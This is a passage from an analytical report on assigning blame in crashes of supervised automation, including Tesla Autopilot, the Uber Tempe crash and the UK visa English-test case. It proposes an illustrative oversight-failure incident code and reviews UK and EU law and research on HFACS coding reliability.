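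The underlying disagreement is about incentives. Tesla and its supporters warn that manufacturers will withhold useful safety features if a reckless driver's misuse can cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. Their opponents can reply that the US has no performance standard for driver monitoring, so without lawsuits a manufacturer has little financial reason to monitor drivers better than its competitors do. Both effects are plausible, and a single verdict is poor evidence of which is larger.

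### Jury percentages as a code

The jury's 67% and 33% split resembles a multi-value field with weights in incident coding. The jury could record both the driver and the manufacturer, and because the shares add up to 100%, an analyst could chart them, which isn't possible with an ordinary list of causes. The driver, McGee, stayed in the record even though he had settled.

The percentages measure fault, however, so the 33% doesn't mean that Autopilot physically caused a third of the crash. Another jury might have chosen 20% or 50%. The percentages also divide fault only between parties, so the 33% doesn't show whether jurors cared most about the steering-wheel check, the lack of road limits or the warnings.

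People can also emphasise only one party's blame when they cite a verdict that divides it. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis and emphasises that the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the same verdict as a major vindication of the plaintiffs and a warning that blaming the driver may not work with juries.

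The verdict partly fits the experiments, since the jury assigned the driver most of the fault. But it also assigned Tesla a third of the fault and $200 million in punitive damages, which is hardly the leniency that Awad and colleagues feared. The jurors heard evidence about Tesla's design and marketing, whereas participants in the experiments read a short story. That evidence may have changed how the jurors divided the blame, though a single trial can't establish this.

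### A prosecution and two settlements

Eight months after the Key Largo crash, another Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, at about 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

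In both the Gardena and Key Largo crashes, a speeding Tesla on Autopilot failed to stop at a junction, and its driver did not intervene. Yet judged by the court outcomes alone, Gardena was a driver's crime and Key Largo involved a partly defective product. The facts may explain some of this difference, but the type of case matters more. Prosecutors in Gardena charged only the driver, so the criminal court had no reason to assign Tesla a share of fault. In Key Largo, the plaintiffs had settled with the driver and went to trial against Tesla.

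Many cases end without a finding. In June 2026, Chen reported in *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Pedestrian Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* that Tesla had settled a case over a 2023 crash in Arizona. Johna Story, 71, had got out of her car to help direct traffic around a collision caused by sun glare when a Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit her. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the settlement terms are undisclosed. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes Story's death as the first known pedestrian fatality linked to Tesla's automation.

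In September, Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, less than two months before the trial date. His Model S had hit a fire truck parked across a California highway with its emergency lights flashing. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*, Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes, and Mendoza Martinez had generally kept contact with the steering wheel. A jury would have had to decide how much they could tell about his attention from that contact. NHTSA faced the same problem in its study of crashes at emergency scenes. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and let the family's misrepresentation claims proceed, without deciding whether they were true.

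A settlement may reflect a weak defence, the cost of a trial or a wish to avoid publicity, so someone coding incident records can't infer fault from it. Settlements also make the remaining verdicts unrepresentative. If Tesla tends to settle the cases it expects to lose, juries will see disproportionately many cases in which the driver behaved badly, and the percentages of fault they assign will overstate how much drivers are to blame on average.

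### The UK's user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle part of the question before crashes happen. It creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, for someone who sits where they could take control of an authorised self-driving car but is not driving it. While the self-driving feature is on, this person commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the regulator can penalise the company responsible for its self-driving system, for example by fining it or withdrawing authorisation.

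The law also separates compensation and investigation from punishment. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents in order to reduce future risk, without assigning blame or liability. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so British courts have not yet tested it.

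The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as being fit to drive and making sure the car is insured. They also lose their protection from driving offences if the car asks them to take over and they have not done so by the end of a set transition period. From then on, the law treats them as the driver, even if they have not touched the controls. They therefore need a clear enough alert and enough time to take over, and the drivers in Beckers and colleagues' stories had neither.

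The Act would not protect most of the people in this account, because it does not count a car as driving itself if someone has to monitor it and be ready to intervene immediately. This rules out Level 2 systems such as Autopilot and BlueCruise, as well as a prototype with a safety operator like Vasquez. Supervisors in those cars remain drivers under British law and are liable for offences as drivers. The Act may still help them indirectly, because it makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

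## What an oversight-failure code would record

Hoffmann's "failures of human oversight" is the existing category that comes closest to describing these crashes. But it has no rules for which events belong in it, so two coders could apply it to quite different sets of crashes. The more detailed code described here is an illustration that no agency or database uses. Most of its parts come from published work on supervision, accidents and fault, but the entry rules, the answer scale and the way the parts fit together are new.

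### Entry conditions

An event would get the code only if it met three conditions:

1. Someone had the task of monitoring an automated system and correcting it.
2. The system needed correction, because it was causing harm or would soon cause harm unless someone intervened.
3. No effective correction came in time.

The first condition follows Sheridan and Hennessy's account of supervision. A coder would look for the task in a job description, an owner's manual or the law, regardless of what the person believed the job was. A Level 2 driver who thinks the car drives itself still has the task, but a passenger in a robotaxi doesn't.

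The second condition refers to a need for correction rather than a malfunction, because a system can cause harm while working as intended. Ford's adaptive cruise control, for example, is designed to ignore some stopped vehicles at high speed. The condition can also be met when someone else created the danger, such as a truck driver who failed to give way.

The third condition covers corrections that were late, ineffective or never made. It does not require that the supervisor could have done better, because coders would then have to settle the hardest question about an event before they could open a record of it. The drawback is that some events nobody could have prevented would be labeled "oversight failure", and only the more detailed entries would show this.

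### Leveson's control-based model

Those detailed entries, or sub-codes, come from STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model by MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, who explains it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). NHTSA's crash survey treated a crash as a chain of events and recorded the last one. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, so an accident happens when the people and machines that control a process fail to keep it within safe limits, even if every part works as designed.

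Applied to an accident, the method runs roughly like this:

1. State the limit that should have held. In Tempe, the car should not have driven into someone crossing the road.
2. Work out who controls whom. Arizona regulated Uber, Uber's managers directed the operator, the operator supervised the software, and the software drove the car. Instructions pass down this structure, and information about what is happening passes back up.
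3. Find the unsafe control action at each level. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. Ask why the controller did that. Every controller works from some picture of the process, which Leveson calls a process model. The picture may be wrong because information was missing, late or misleading.
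5. Repeat the analysis one level up.

In Tempe, both the operator and the software acted too late. Uber's managers seldom looked at the video of the operator, so they knew little about how well she was supervising.

Leveson takes from control theory four conditions for any controller: a goal, a way to observe the process, a model of it, and a way to act on it. The first entry condition already covers the goal. The other three each become a question about the supervisor. A fourth question is about time, because a correct command can come too late, and a fifth is about the organisation responsible for the supervisor.

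| Sub-code | Question for the coder | Example of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Were there signs, from the machine or the surroundings, that it needed correction? | Operators at Three Mile Island had no direct indicator of the water level |
| Time | Was there enough time between the first usable sign and the last chance to act? | A car hands over control less than a second before impact, with no earlier sign of danger |
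| Picture | Did the supervisor understand what the automation was doing and what it left to them? | A Tesla driver accidentally switches off the steering and doesn't realise |
| Means | Did the supervisor have working controls and the authority to use them? | A reviewer can see that a result is wrong but has no power to change it |
| Organisation check | Did an organisation check that someone was actually supervising, and act on the results? | A company records its operators but never watches the recordings |

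For each question, a coder would answer "yes", "partly", "no" or "unknown" and note the evidence. "Unknown" is important because crash files often contain little about the supervisor's task, and a coder without that option will tend to guess.

The information question has to cover what was available, whether or not the supervisor noticed it. Otherwise, every driver who looked at a phone would count as lacking information. The picture question needs evidence other than the accident itself, such as an interview or a record of the driver watching an obstacle and doing nothing. Without such evidence, the code would be open to Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity.

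"Means" includes the freedom to override the machine without serious penalty, as well as pedals and buttons. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, an American tool that gives doctors a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Doctors can prescribe against the score, but in some states police can see the prescribing data without a warrant, and doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the score. A coder could reasonably answer "partly" here, because supervisors can override the machine but doing so might end their career.

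Five questions can't replace a full analysis. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, coded 48 reports and other documents on the Tempe crash and grouped the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. According to those documents, Uber's operators could not halt testing if they had a safety concern, and engineers could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests. The five questions have no obvious place for the track tests. The inability to halt testing would fit under "means" only if the coder thought of the operator's job as more than stopping one car. Arizona's role would also go unrecorded unless the coder named the state under "organisation check".

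### Keeping personal conduct in the record

The code needs a separate conduct field, because a record of working conditions alone would leave out things that matter. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, for example, and the record should include that however it describes Ford's camera. The field would have values for deliberate rule-breaking, impairment by alcohol or drugs, medical incapacity, none known and unknown, and more than one could apply.

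The psychologist James Reason distinguished errors, in which people don't achieve what they intended, from violations, in which they deliberately depart from a rule. Failing to notice a hazard is an error, while watching television against a known company rule is a violation, even if the person intended no harm. The coder would record the violation in the conduct field and note whether it was established, probable or only alleged.

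An incident record should be able to include both an entry in the conduct field and the sub-codes. A driver can be drunk in a car whose monitoring system cannot detect drunkenness, and an analyst might want to count such cases.

### Two tests of the lapse

The sub-codes describe the supervisor's situation but not how unusual the lapse was. Two further tests help with that.

Neil Johnston, a specialist in aviation human factors, proposed the substitution test in the 1990s, and Reason made it widely known. The coder imagines replacing the supervisor with someone of similar training and experience, in the same conditions and with only the information available at the time. If the replacement would probably have done the same, the supervisor's character explains little. Private drivers have no formal training in supervision, so the coder compares them with a typical owner.

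Whether other supervisors would have lapsed in the same way depends heavily on how the coder describes the lapse. Many of Uber's operators might have looked away from the road for a few seconds on a familiar route, but presumably far fewer would have streamed a programme for the whole trip. The coder should record the description used and some evidence of what other supervisors do. How common the conduct is does not show whether it was acceptable, since a whole workforce can fall into a dangerous habit.

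Under the foreseeability test, the coder would judge whether the designer of the supervisory arrangement could have expected the lapse. The test extends NHTSA's idea of foreseeable misuse to lapses that break no instruction. To limit hindsight bias, the coder would list only evidence from before the event, such as earlier incidents, published research or the designer's own data.

The tests can lead to different conclusions about the same lapse. Suppose one driver in 200 makes a particular mistake each year. A typical driver doesn't make it, so the substitution test points to the individual. But a manufacturer whose cars have two million drivers should expect 10,000 such mistakes a year. Most drivers on the Volvo track avoided the obstacle when the car didn't brake, but 28% failed to, which is too many for a designer to call unexpected.

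### The Katy crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car went straight through the junction at the end of the street, which had a 30 mph limit, and was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

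The driver told investigators that he had "passed out" while the car was driving itself, according to ABC13 Houston's *Driver overrode Tesla's autopilot seconds before crashing into Katy-area home, killing woman* (2026), which draws on court records. Tests found no alcohol or street drugs and no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. The car's data showed that he did not brake, and investigators found no mechanical fault. He had used Full Self-Driving without problems for several food deliveries before the crash, and had searched online for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". He faces a manslaughter charge.

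The Katy crash meets the first entry condition, because a Level 2 driver has to supervise. It doesn't meet the second on the evidence so far, because the dangerous command came from the driver's foot and nobody has shown that the software was about to cause harm before that. In Leveson's terms, the driver gave a harmful command, whereas the drivers in the other crashes failed to give a necessary one. A coder should record Katy as a manual override, not an oversight failure, subject to NTSB's final report. NHTSA's reporting order would still count it as a crash with the automation engaged, so the two totals would differ.

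The findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash, as Shepardson (2026) writes in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, but they don't establish why he pressed the pedal. A Tesla executive wrote that the accelerator was still down after the impact, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That could fit a driver who had lost consciousness, pressed the wrong pedal or accelerated on purpose.

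If he was unconscious, the question is whether the car should have detected this and refused the command. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that Avila's family has sued both the driver and Tesla, alleging that the driver-assistance design was defective. An oversight-failure code would cover drivers who fail to correct the car, so a car's failure to correct its driver should have a separate code. A total that mixed the two would be hard to interpret.

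An override doesn't always rule out an oversight failure. In Key Largo, McGee overrode the car's speed control with his foot while Autopilot was still on and steering. A coder has to ask which tasks the car was still performing and whether any of them needed correction.

### The English-test case

The code should also work for incidents that don't involve cars. Hoffmann describes a British case involving the Test of English for International Communication, which immigrants could take to prove their English for a visa. The testing company, ETS, used voice-recognition software to look for people who had taken the test for several candidates. When the software flagged a recording, two staff members had to agree before ETS classed the result as invalid.

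According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. The reviewers classed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid and the rest as questionable. The UK government used these results to cancel thousands of visas and begin deportations.

Arithmetic shows why 97% should have worried someone. Suppose a share c of candidates really cheated and the software caught all of them. If it also flagged a share f of honest candidates, the total share flagged is c + (1 − c)f.

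| Share who cheated (c) | Share of honest candidates flagged (f) if the total is 97% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 75% | 88% |
| 90% | 70% |

If the software missed some cheats, it must have flagged even more honest candidates. So unless nearly everyone cheated, its results needed a lot of correction. However, the 97% may not be the software's own flag rate. According to Hoffmann, reviewers put every flagged test into one of two suspect classes, so 97% could instead be the share of tests that ETS finally treated as suspect. In that case, we could learn nothing about the software alone from the table.

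It is also debatable whether the case meets the first entry condition. The reviewers had to approve each result before it took effect, whereas a driver has to interrupt a car that is already moving. A coder who counted only strict supervisory control would exclude the case. Another could include it because ETS relied on the reviewers to catch the software's errors, and Uber put a person in the car for the same reason.

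The reviewers declined to confirm a large minority of flags, so they did not simply approve everything. Hoffmann suggests that they confirmed the rest probably partly because of two biases, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is and to stay close to the first answer one sees. This explanation is plausible but inferred from the results, and Hoffmann notes that it is unclear whether the reviewers had any expertise in comparing voices.

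A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts 10% of false flags. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 1%. If the machine's flags lead them to make the same mistakes, both will accept 10%.

### Six cases recoded

The table applies the illustrative code to the six cases. Where it gives no reason for an answer, the evidence is fairly straightforward.

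| Case | Entry conditions | Sub-codes | Conduct | Where coders could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Met: the software did not brake for a pedestrian | Information: partly, because the pedestrian was visible but the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Time: yes, narrowly. Picture: unknown. Means: yes. Organisation check: no, because Uber seldom reviewed its video | Broke the phone rule, according to NTSB | Time: Green argues that few operators would have reacted soon enough |
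| Mountain View, 2018 | Met: Autopilot steered out of its lane | Information: yes. Time: probably. Picture: unknown. Means: yes. Organisation check: partly, because Tesla's car checked only the steering wheel | Probably playing a phone game | Picture: the driver had told his family that the car veered at this spot, so he may have understood the fault and relied on the car anyway |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Met: Autopilot did not brake for a crossing truck | Information: yes. Time: yes. Picture: unknown, because NTSB inferred overreliance from the lack of response. Means: yes. Organisation check: partly, as in Mountain View | None known | Entry: a coder might treat the truck driver's failure to give way as the whole event |
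| Philadelphia, 2024 | Met: the Ford did not slow for a stopped car | Information: yes. Time: unknown, because speeding shortened it. Picture: unknown. Means: yes. Organisation check: partly, because the camera could mistake a phone for the road and could not detect drunkenness | Alcohol and speeding; probable phone use | Organisation check: "partly" gives credit for a camera that registered the driver as attentive |
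| Katy, 2026 | Not met on present evidence: the driver overrode the system | Not coded | Unknown; the driver says he passed out | Entry: a coder might hold that the car should have refused the command |
| English test | Met, if approving results counts as monitoring | Information: partly, because reviewers had the recordings but may not have known the overall flag rate. Time: unknown. Picture: unknown. Means: yes. Organisation check: no, because nobody examined the overall pattern | None reported | Entry, and whether the results alone are enough to show a false picture |

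"Picture" is unknown in all five cases that meet the entry conditions, partly because the evidence rule is strict. A coder who accepted NTSB's findings of overreliance would answer "no" more often. Another reason is that people rarely find out what a supervisor believed, particularly when the supervisor died.

The question about the organisation is more useful. No case gets a clear "yes", but "no" and "partly" call for different remedies. Uber needed to use the camera it had, while Tesla and Ford needed better ways to measure attention.

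The two tests apply to the same five cases:

| Case | Would a typical person have done the same? | What warning did the designer have? |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Probably not, if the lapse was streaming throughout the trip; possibly, if it was a few seconds' inattention | Its own data: Uber had caught 18 operators using phones |
| Mountain View | Probably not, if the driver was playing a game | An earlier crash: in 2017, NTSB had criticised how Autopilot checked attention |
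| Delray Beach | Unknown, because there is little evidence of what the driver was doing | An earlier crash: Williston was almost identical |
| Philadelphia | No | General knowledge: people drink and use phones at the wheel |
| English test | Possibly, since the pattern continued for three years | Its own data, if the software really flagged 97% of tests |

All five lapses were foreseeable in some sense, so a yes-or-no field for foreseeability would be almost useless. A field for the kind of warning the company had would be more informative, because a company whose own records show the problem has less excuse than one that knows only that people sometimes drive drunk.

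Two coders should code the same events separately before anyone uses such codes to compare companies. Percentage agreement can overstate their reliability when one answer is common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Suppose each coder answers "no" to the organisation question for 80 of 100 events and "yes" for 20, and they agree on 84. They would agree on 68 by chance, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is then 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 0.5, only moderate agreement. The disagreements in the table suggest that the entry conditions would need testing first, because coders who include different events will produce different totals however well they agree on everything else.

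### What EU law requires of supervision

The EU's AI Act addresses many of the same conditions before an accident. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 adds duties for deployers, the organisations that use these systems.

| Sub-code | Closest requirement in Articles 14 and 26 |
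|---|---|
| Information | Overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies |
| Time | No minimum time to respond |
| Picture | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much |
| Means | Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system |
| Organisation check | Deployers must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |

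Neither article expressly requires anyone to check that the overseer is paying attention. A provider could put such a check in its instructions, which deployers must follow, but Uber's experience suggests that the check should not be optional. Article 14 also requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately before anyone acts on them. ETS had a two-person rule for its voice matches, but the rule's value would depend on how independently the two people judged each match.

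Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. These include death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Wrongly cancelled visas might count as such a breach.

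The provider must report an incident once it has established that the system caused it or that a causal link is reasonably likely. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the general deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, shortened to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

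The article does not require information on who was supervising, what they could see or whether anyone checked on them. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on a standard form for these reports, and that form would be a natural place to ask for this information.

Article 73 now applies, but Article 14 doesn't yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

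| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as education and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 73 | 2 August 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert lists the Article 73 reporting duty as applicable since August for AI in certain regulated products. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. A provider could argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply.

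Both articles largely do not apply to cars. The amended Act applies only a few provisions to a group of products that includes motor vehicles, and Articles 14 and 73 are not among them. Instead, EU officials must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when they write certain detailed vehicle rules. So none of the five crashes in the recoding table would have led to an Article 73 report, even in Europe. The articles might cover a system like the one ETS used, either as a tool for detecting cheating or because of its role in visa decisions.

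Even where Article 73 applies, the provider may not know enough to fill in the sub-codes. It knows how its software behaved, but the deployer usually knows how many cases each reviewer had to handle, how much time they had and whether a manager ever looked at the pattern of decisions. The provider could therefore leave "time" and "organisation check" unknown even if it met every deadline.

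## Whether a different code changes the attribution

No published study appears to have given coders an oversight-failure code and compared their results with those of coders who lacked one. Researchers have gathered less direct evidence by applying several methods to the Tempe crash, recoding aviation accidents with a scheme that includes organisations, and changing the wording of crash reports to see whom readers blame.

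### Eight methods applied to Tempe

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019) analysed the Tempe crash with eight methods, including Leveson's STAMP, to find out which one a national road-crash investigation body in the UK should use.

| Method | How it represents an accident | What it brought out about Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential timed event plotting | A timeline for each person or machine involved | The operator's glances, the software's changing labels and the late steering |
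| Fault tree | Conditions that together produced the accident | Herzberg's crossing, the disabled Volvo braking and the operator's late response, with long solo shifts behind the last |
| Bow-tie | Threats, and the defences that should have stopped them | Six threats, with no defence that worked |
| Functional resonance analysis (FRAM) | Functions whose ordinary variation can combine badly | Seven of 13 functions, divided among Herzberg, the car and the operator |
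| Event analysis of systemic teamwork (EAST) | Networks of tasks, information and actors | Failures in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information and 5 of 19 actors, including Herzberg and the car |
| Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) | Fixed categories at four levels | The operator's alleged streaming, alongside her heavy workload and Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour |
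| STAMP | A hierarchy of controllers | Flaws at every level, from missing international standards to the missing alert |
| AcciMap | Decisions and events at several levels of society, linked by arrows | 39 decisions, actions and events, and 19 parties with possible influence |

Stanton and colleagues applied each method to the same facts, so most of the variation comes from the methods. The timeline has no place for Uber's managers. In the written summary of the STAMP analysis, by contrast, the operator appears only as someone Uber's training had not kept off her phone and the car did not warn. A reader would attribute the crash to a different party depending on which of these two analyses they used. However, the researchers knew what each method was supposed to bring out, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

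Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, but their ranking deserves caution. RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), a report from the same project, describes the comparison as expert judgement. Two of the four sets of criteria came from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose work is the basis of AcciMap. For most of the methods, Stanton and colleagues found little evidence that different analysts would reach the same results.

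A broad method doesn't correct factual errors either. Stanton and colleagues did their analysis before NTSB published its final report, relying on a preliminary report and news articles. They wrote that the road had no lighting and counted the unlit street among the six threats in their bow-tie. NTSB found that street lights illuminated the road.

### Macrae's patterns

Macrae had the final NTSB report and labelled every relevant detail in the documents, without starting from a fixed list of causes. Macrae then compared and merged the labels until a small set of patterns could account for the crash.

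Several of these patterns concern supervision. A "vigilance dependency" exists where safety relies on someone watching from moment to moment. "Supervisory degradation" means an organisation has weakened its support for this person or its checks on them, as Uber did when it removed the second operator. "Invisible automation" covers the missing alert during the one-second braking delay. A coder could use the last two almost unchanged as reasons for answering "no" or "partly" to the questions about organisation and information.

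The structural, organisational and technological domains of Macrae's framework together contain 14 patterns, and none is a category for the operator's own misconduct. This is unsurprising, because Macrae was looking for social and technical sources of risk and drew on existing theories about them. Macrae also calls the framework provisional, since it comes from a single case.

### What you look for is what you find

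Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) had already named this problem in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a study of eight accident investigation manuals. Every manual contains assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter, even if its writers never state them. An investigator who follows the manual will tend to find causes that fit those assumptions, and those causes typically become the things to fix.

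The eight manuals generally covered people, technology, organisations and information, but all of them used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several factors combine along a path to the accident. An investigator using such a model can easily record a missing safeguard, but may have more trouble recording a gradual change such as Uber's growing confidence in its tests.

The study is better evidence about manuals than about investigators, because experienced investigators can depart from a manual and the researchers did not give the same accident to teams with different manuals. NHTSA's critical reason, which allows only one answer per crash, is a clearer example of the principle.

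### The test from aviation

The closest thing to a trial of a broader code comes from aviation. HFACS, one of the eight methods in the Tempe comparison, has 19 categories at four levels:

1. Unsafe acts are errors and violations by people such as pilots.
2. Preconditions are circumstances that make unsafe acts more likely, including bad weather, distraction, poor teamwork and badly designed automation.
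3. Unsafe supervision covers middle managers who train people poorly, plan unsafe schedules or leave known problems uncorrected.
4. Organisational influences are senior managers' decisions about budgets, procedures and risk, along with the organisation's general climate.

"Supervision" at the third level of the scheme means company oversight, not a pilot watching an autopilot. The US Navy and Marine Corps introduced the scheme in 1997, and researchers still use it. *An Analysis of Commercial Aircraft Accidents* (2025) applied it to 57 US airline accidents from 2020 to 2024.

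Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006), in *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, tested how much the upper levels would add. Trained pilots classified the causes of 1,020 US accidents from 1990 to 2002 that involved an error by aircrew or their supervisors.

| Level | Most common category | Share of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors, such as poor aircraft handling | 56.5% |
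| Preconditions | Physical environment, such as weather or darkness | 58.0% |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | 3.5% |
| Organisational influences | Operational process, such as missing procedures | 4.9% |

The categories at the top two levels add up to 104 accidents, or about 10%, but the true share is lower if any accident had more than one of these causes. The pilots recorded no cases of managers failing to correct a known problem. They assigned only 15 accidents to the technological environment, the category that includes automation.

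Airline managers may contribute to accidents more often than these low numbers suggest. Shappell and colleagues told the pilots to classify only causes that the NTSB had identified, so if an investigator had never asked about the training budget, the new category for budgets stayed empty. The study also excluded accidents with an organisational cause but no error by aircrew or supervisors.

Shappell and colleagues themselves asked whether investigators were under-reporting management failures. They cited a 2005 study by Gaur of 48 civil aviation accidents in India, which attributed 52% at least partly to organisational influences and 25% to unsafe supervision. The sample is small and Indian operators may really have had more of these problems, but differences in what investigators looked for could also explain much of the gap.

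The aviation results suggest that adding a code to an old database would achieve little for supervised automation. A coder working from a police form would have to answer "unknown" when asked whether an organisation checked on the supervisor. The code would probably be more useful if investigators had its questions before collecting evidence.

An HFACS code can also imply a finding that nobody has made. HFACS divides violations into routine ones, which are habitual and often tolerated by management, and exceptional ones, which are neither. Stanton and colleagues classified the operator's alleged streaming as routine, which implies that it was habitual and that Uber may have tolerated it. They did so before NTSB published its figures on phone use by Uber's operators. Shappell and colleagues merged the two types of violation because most accident reports lacked the detail needed to tell them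 apart.

### Whether coders agree

In the US aviation study, pilots received about 16 hours of training, and at least two of them independently coded each accident. They agreed on more than 85% of classifications, but other results are mixed.

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement, with better results after more training. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, had 125 safety professionals classify 95 causes from real events and judged the scheme reliable. Shappell and Wiegmann, who created HFACS, helped write both papers. In contrast, *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, a study of military air traffic control, found low agreement on categories among both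 controllers and human-factors specialists.

Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that the 2015 review had counted three studies as favourable even though their authors considered agreement on the actual causes too low. One of the three was *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010), in which 22 military officers coded an interview about a serious aviation incident. The average kappa was 0.75, which is usually considered good, but the officers agreed most about factors that had not contributed.

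Suppose a scheme has 150 codes and two coders each choose five, with none in common. They disagree completely about what caused the accident but agree on the 140 codes that neither chose, or 93% of the total. An average across all the codes can hide the same problem.

The Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015. Burnham attributed the decision to poor reliability. Shappell replied in the same journal that the military version of the coding scheme had 147 extra subcategories, and that the Air Force should have cut those instead of abandoning the scheme.

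An oversight-failure code with five questions avoids the problem of 147 subcategories, but coders would have to identify the causes of an incident before classifying them. Shappell's reply lists this extra task among the reasons some studies found low agreement. Ergai and colleagues gave their participants causes that someone had already identified, so the better HFACS results probably overstate how well coders using the five questions would agree.

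### How wording changes blame

Most people learn about a crash from a news story rather than a database. In a 2019 US experiment, Goddard, Ralph and colleagues gave readers one of three versions of a story about a driver who killed a pedestrian. One focused on the pedestrian, another focused on the driver, and the third added a paragraph of context to the driver-focused text. BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023) reports that focusing on the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30%. According to Gizmodo Australia, the added paragraph described rising pedestrian deaths on a fast road with few streetlights, and people who read it were far more likely to blame "other" factors.

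von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment with 1,537 people in Germany, who divided responsibility so that it added up to 100%:

| Version of the story | Pedestrian | Driver | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual newspaper wording | 48.9% | 43.5% | 7.6% |
| Focus on the driver | 44.4% | 48.1% | 7.5% |
| Focus on the driver, with context | 33.2% | 54.8% | 12.0% |

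Changing the grammar and vocabulary shifted four or five percentage points of blame from the pedestrian to the driver. The version with context had a larger effect, but it both described the road and earlier deaths and left out the usual claim that the driver had not seen the pedestrian. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

German readers who learned about the road blamed the driver more, and "other" rose only to 12%. This may be because they were choosing between a driver and a victim, whereas readers of a story about supervised automation would be choosing between a driver and a company. In Beckers and colleagues' experiment, which is closer to that case, participants blamed the driver even when they recognised that the driver had little chance to act.

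The effect on remedies may matter more. In both countries, context increased support for changes to the road or its rules. In Germany it also reduced support for campaigns aimed at individual behaviour. Readers can apparently hold a driver responsible and still prefer to change the road. The same might happen with supervised automation, but neither experiment compared a label such as "driver inattention" with "oversight failure".

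### Objections to an oversight-failure code

Some safety researchers would say that a different code only renames human error. Dekker (2017), in a field guide for investigators, warns that investigations ending with "loss of situation awareness", "procedural violation" or "managerial deficiencies" have still ended with human error under another label. The alternative is to start from the error and ask how it relates to people's tools, tasks and organisation.

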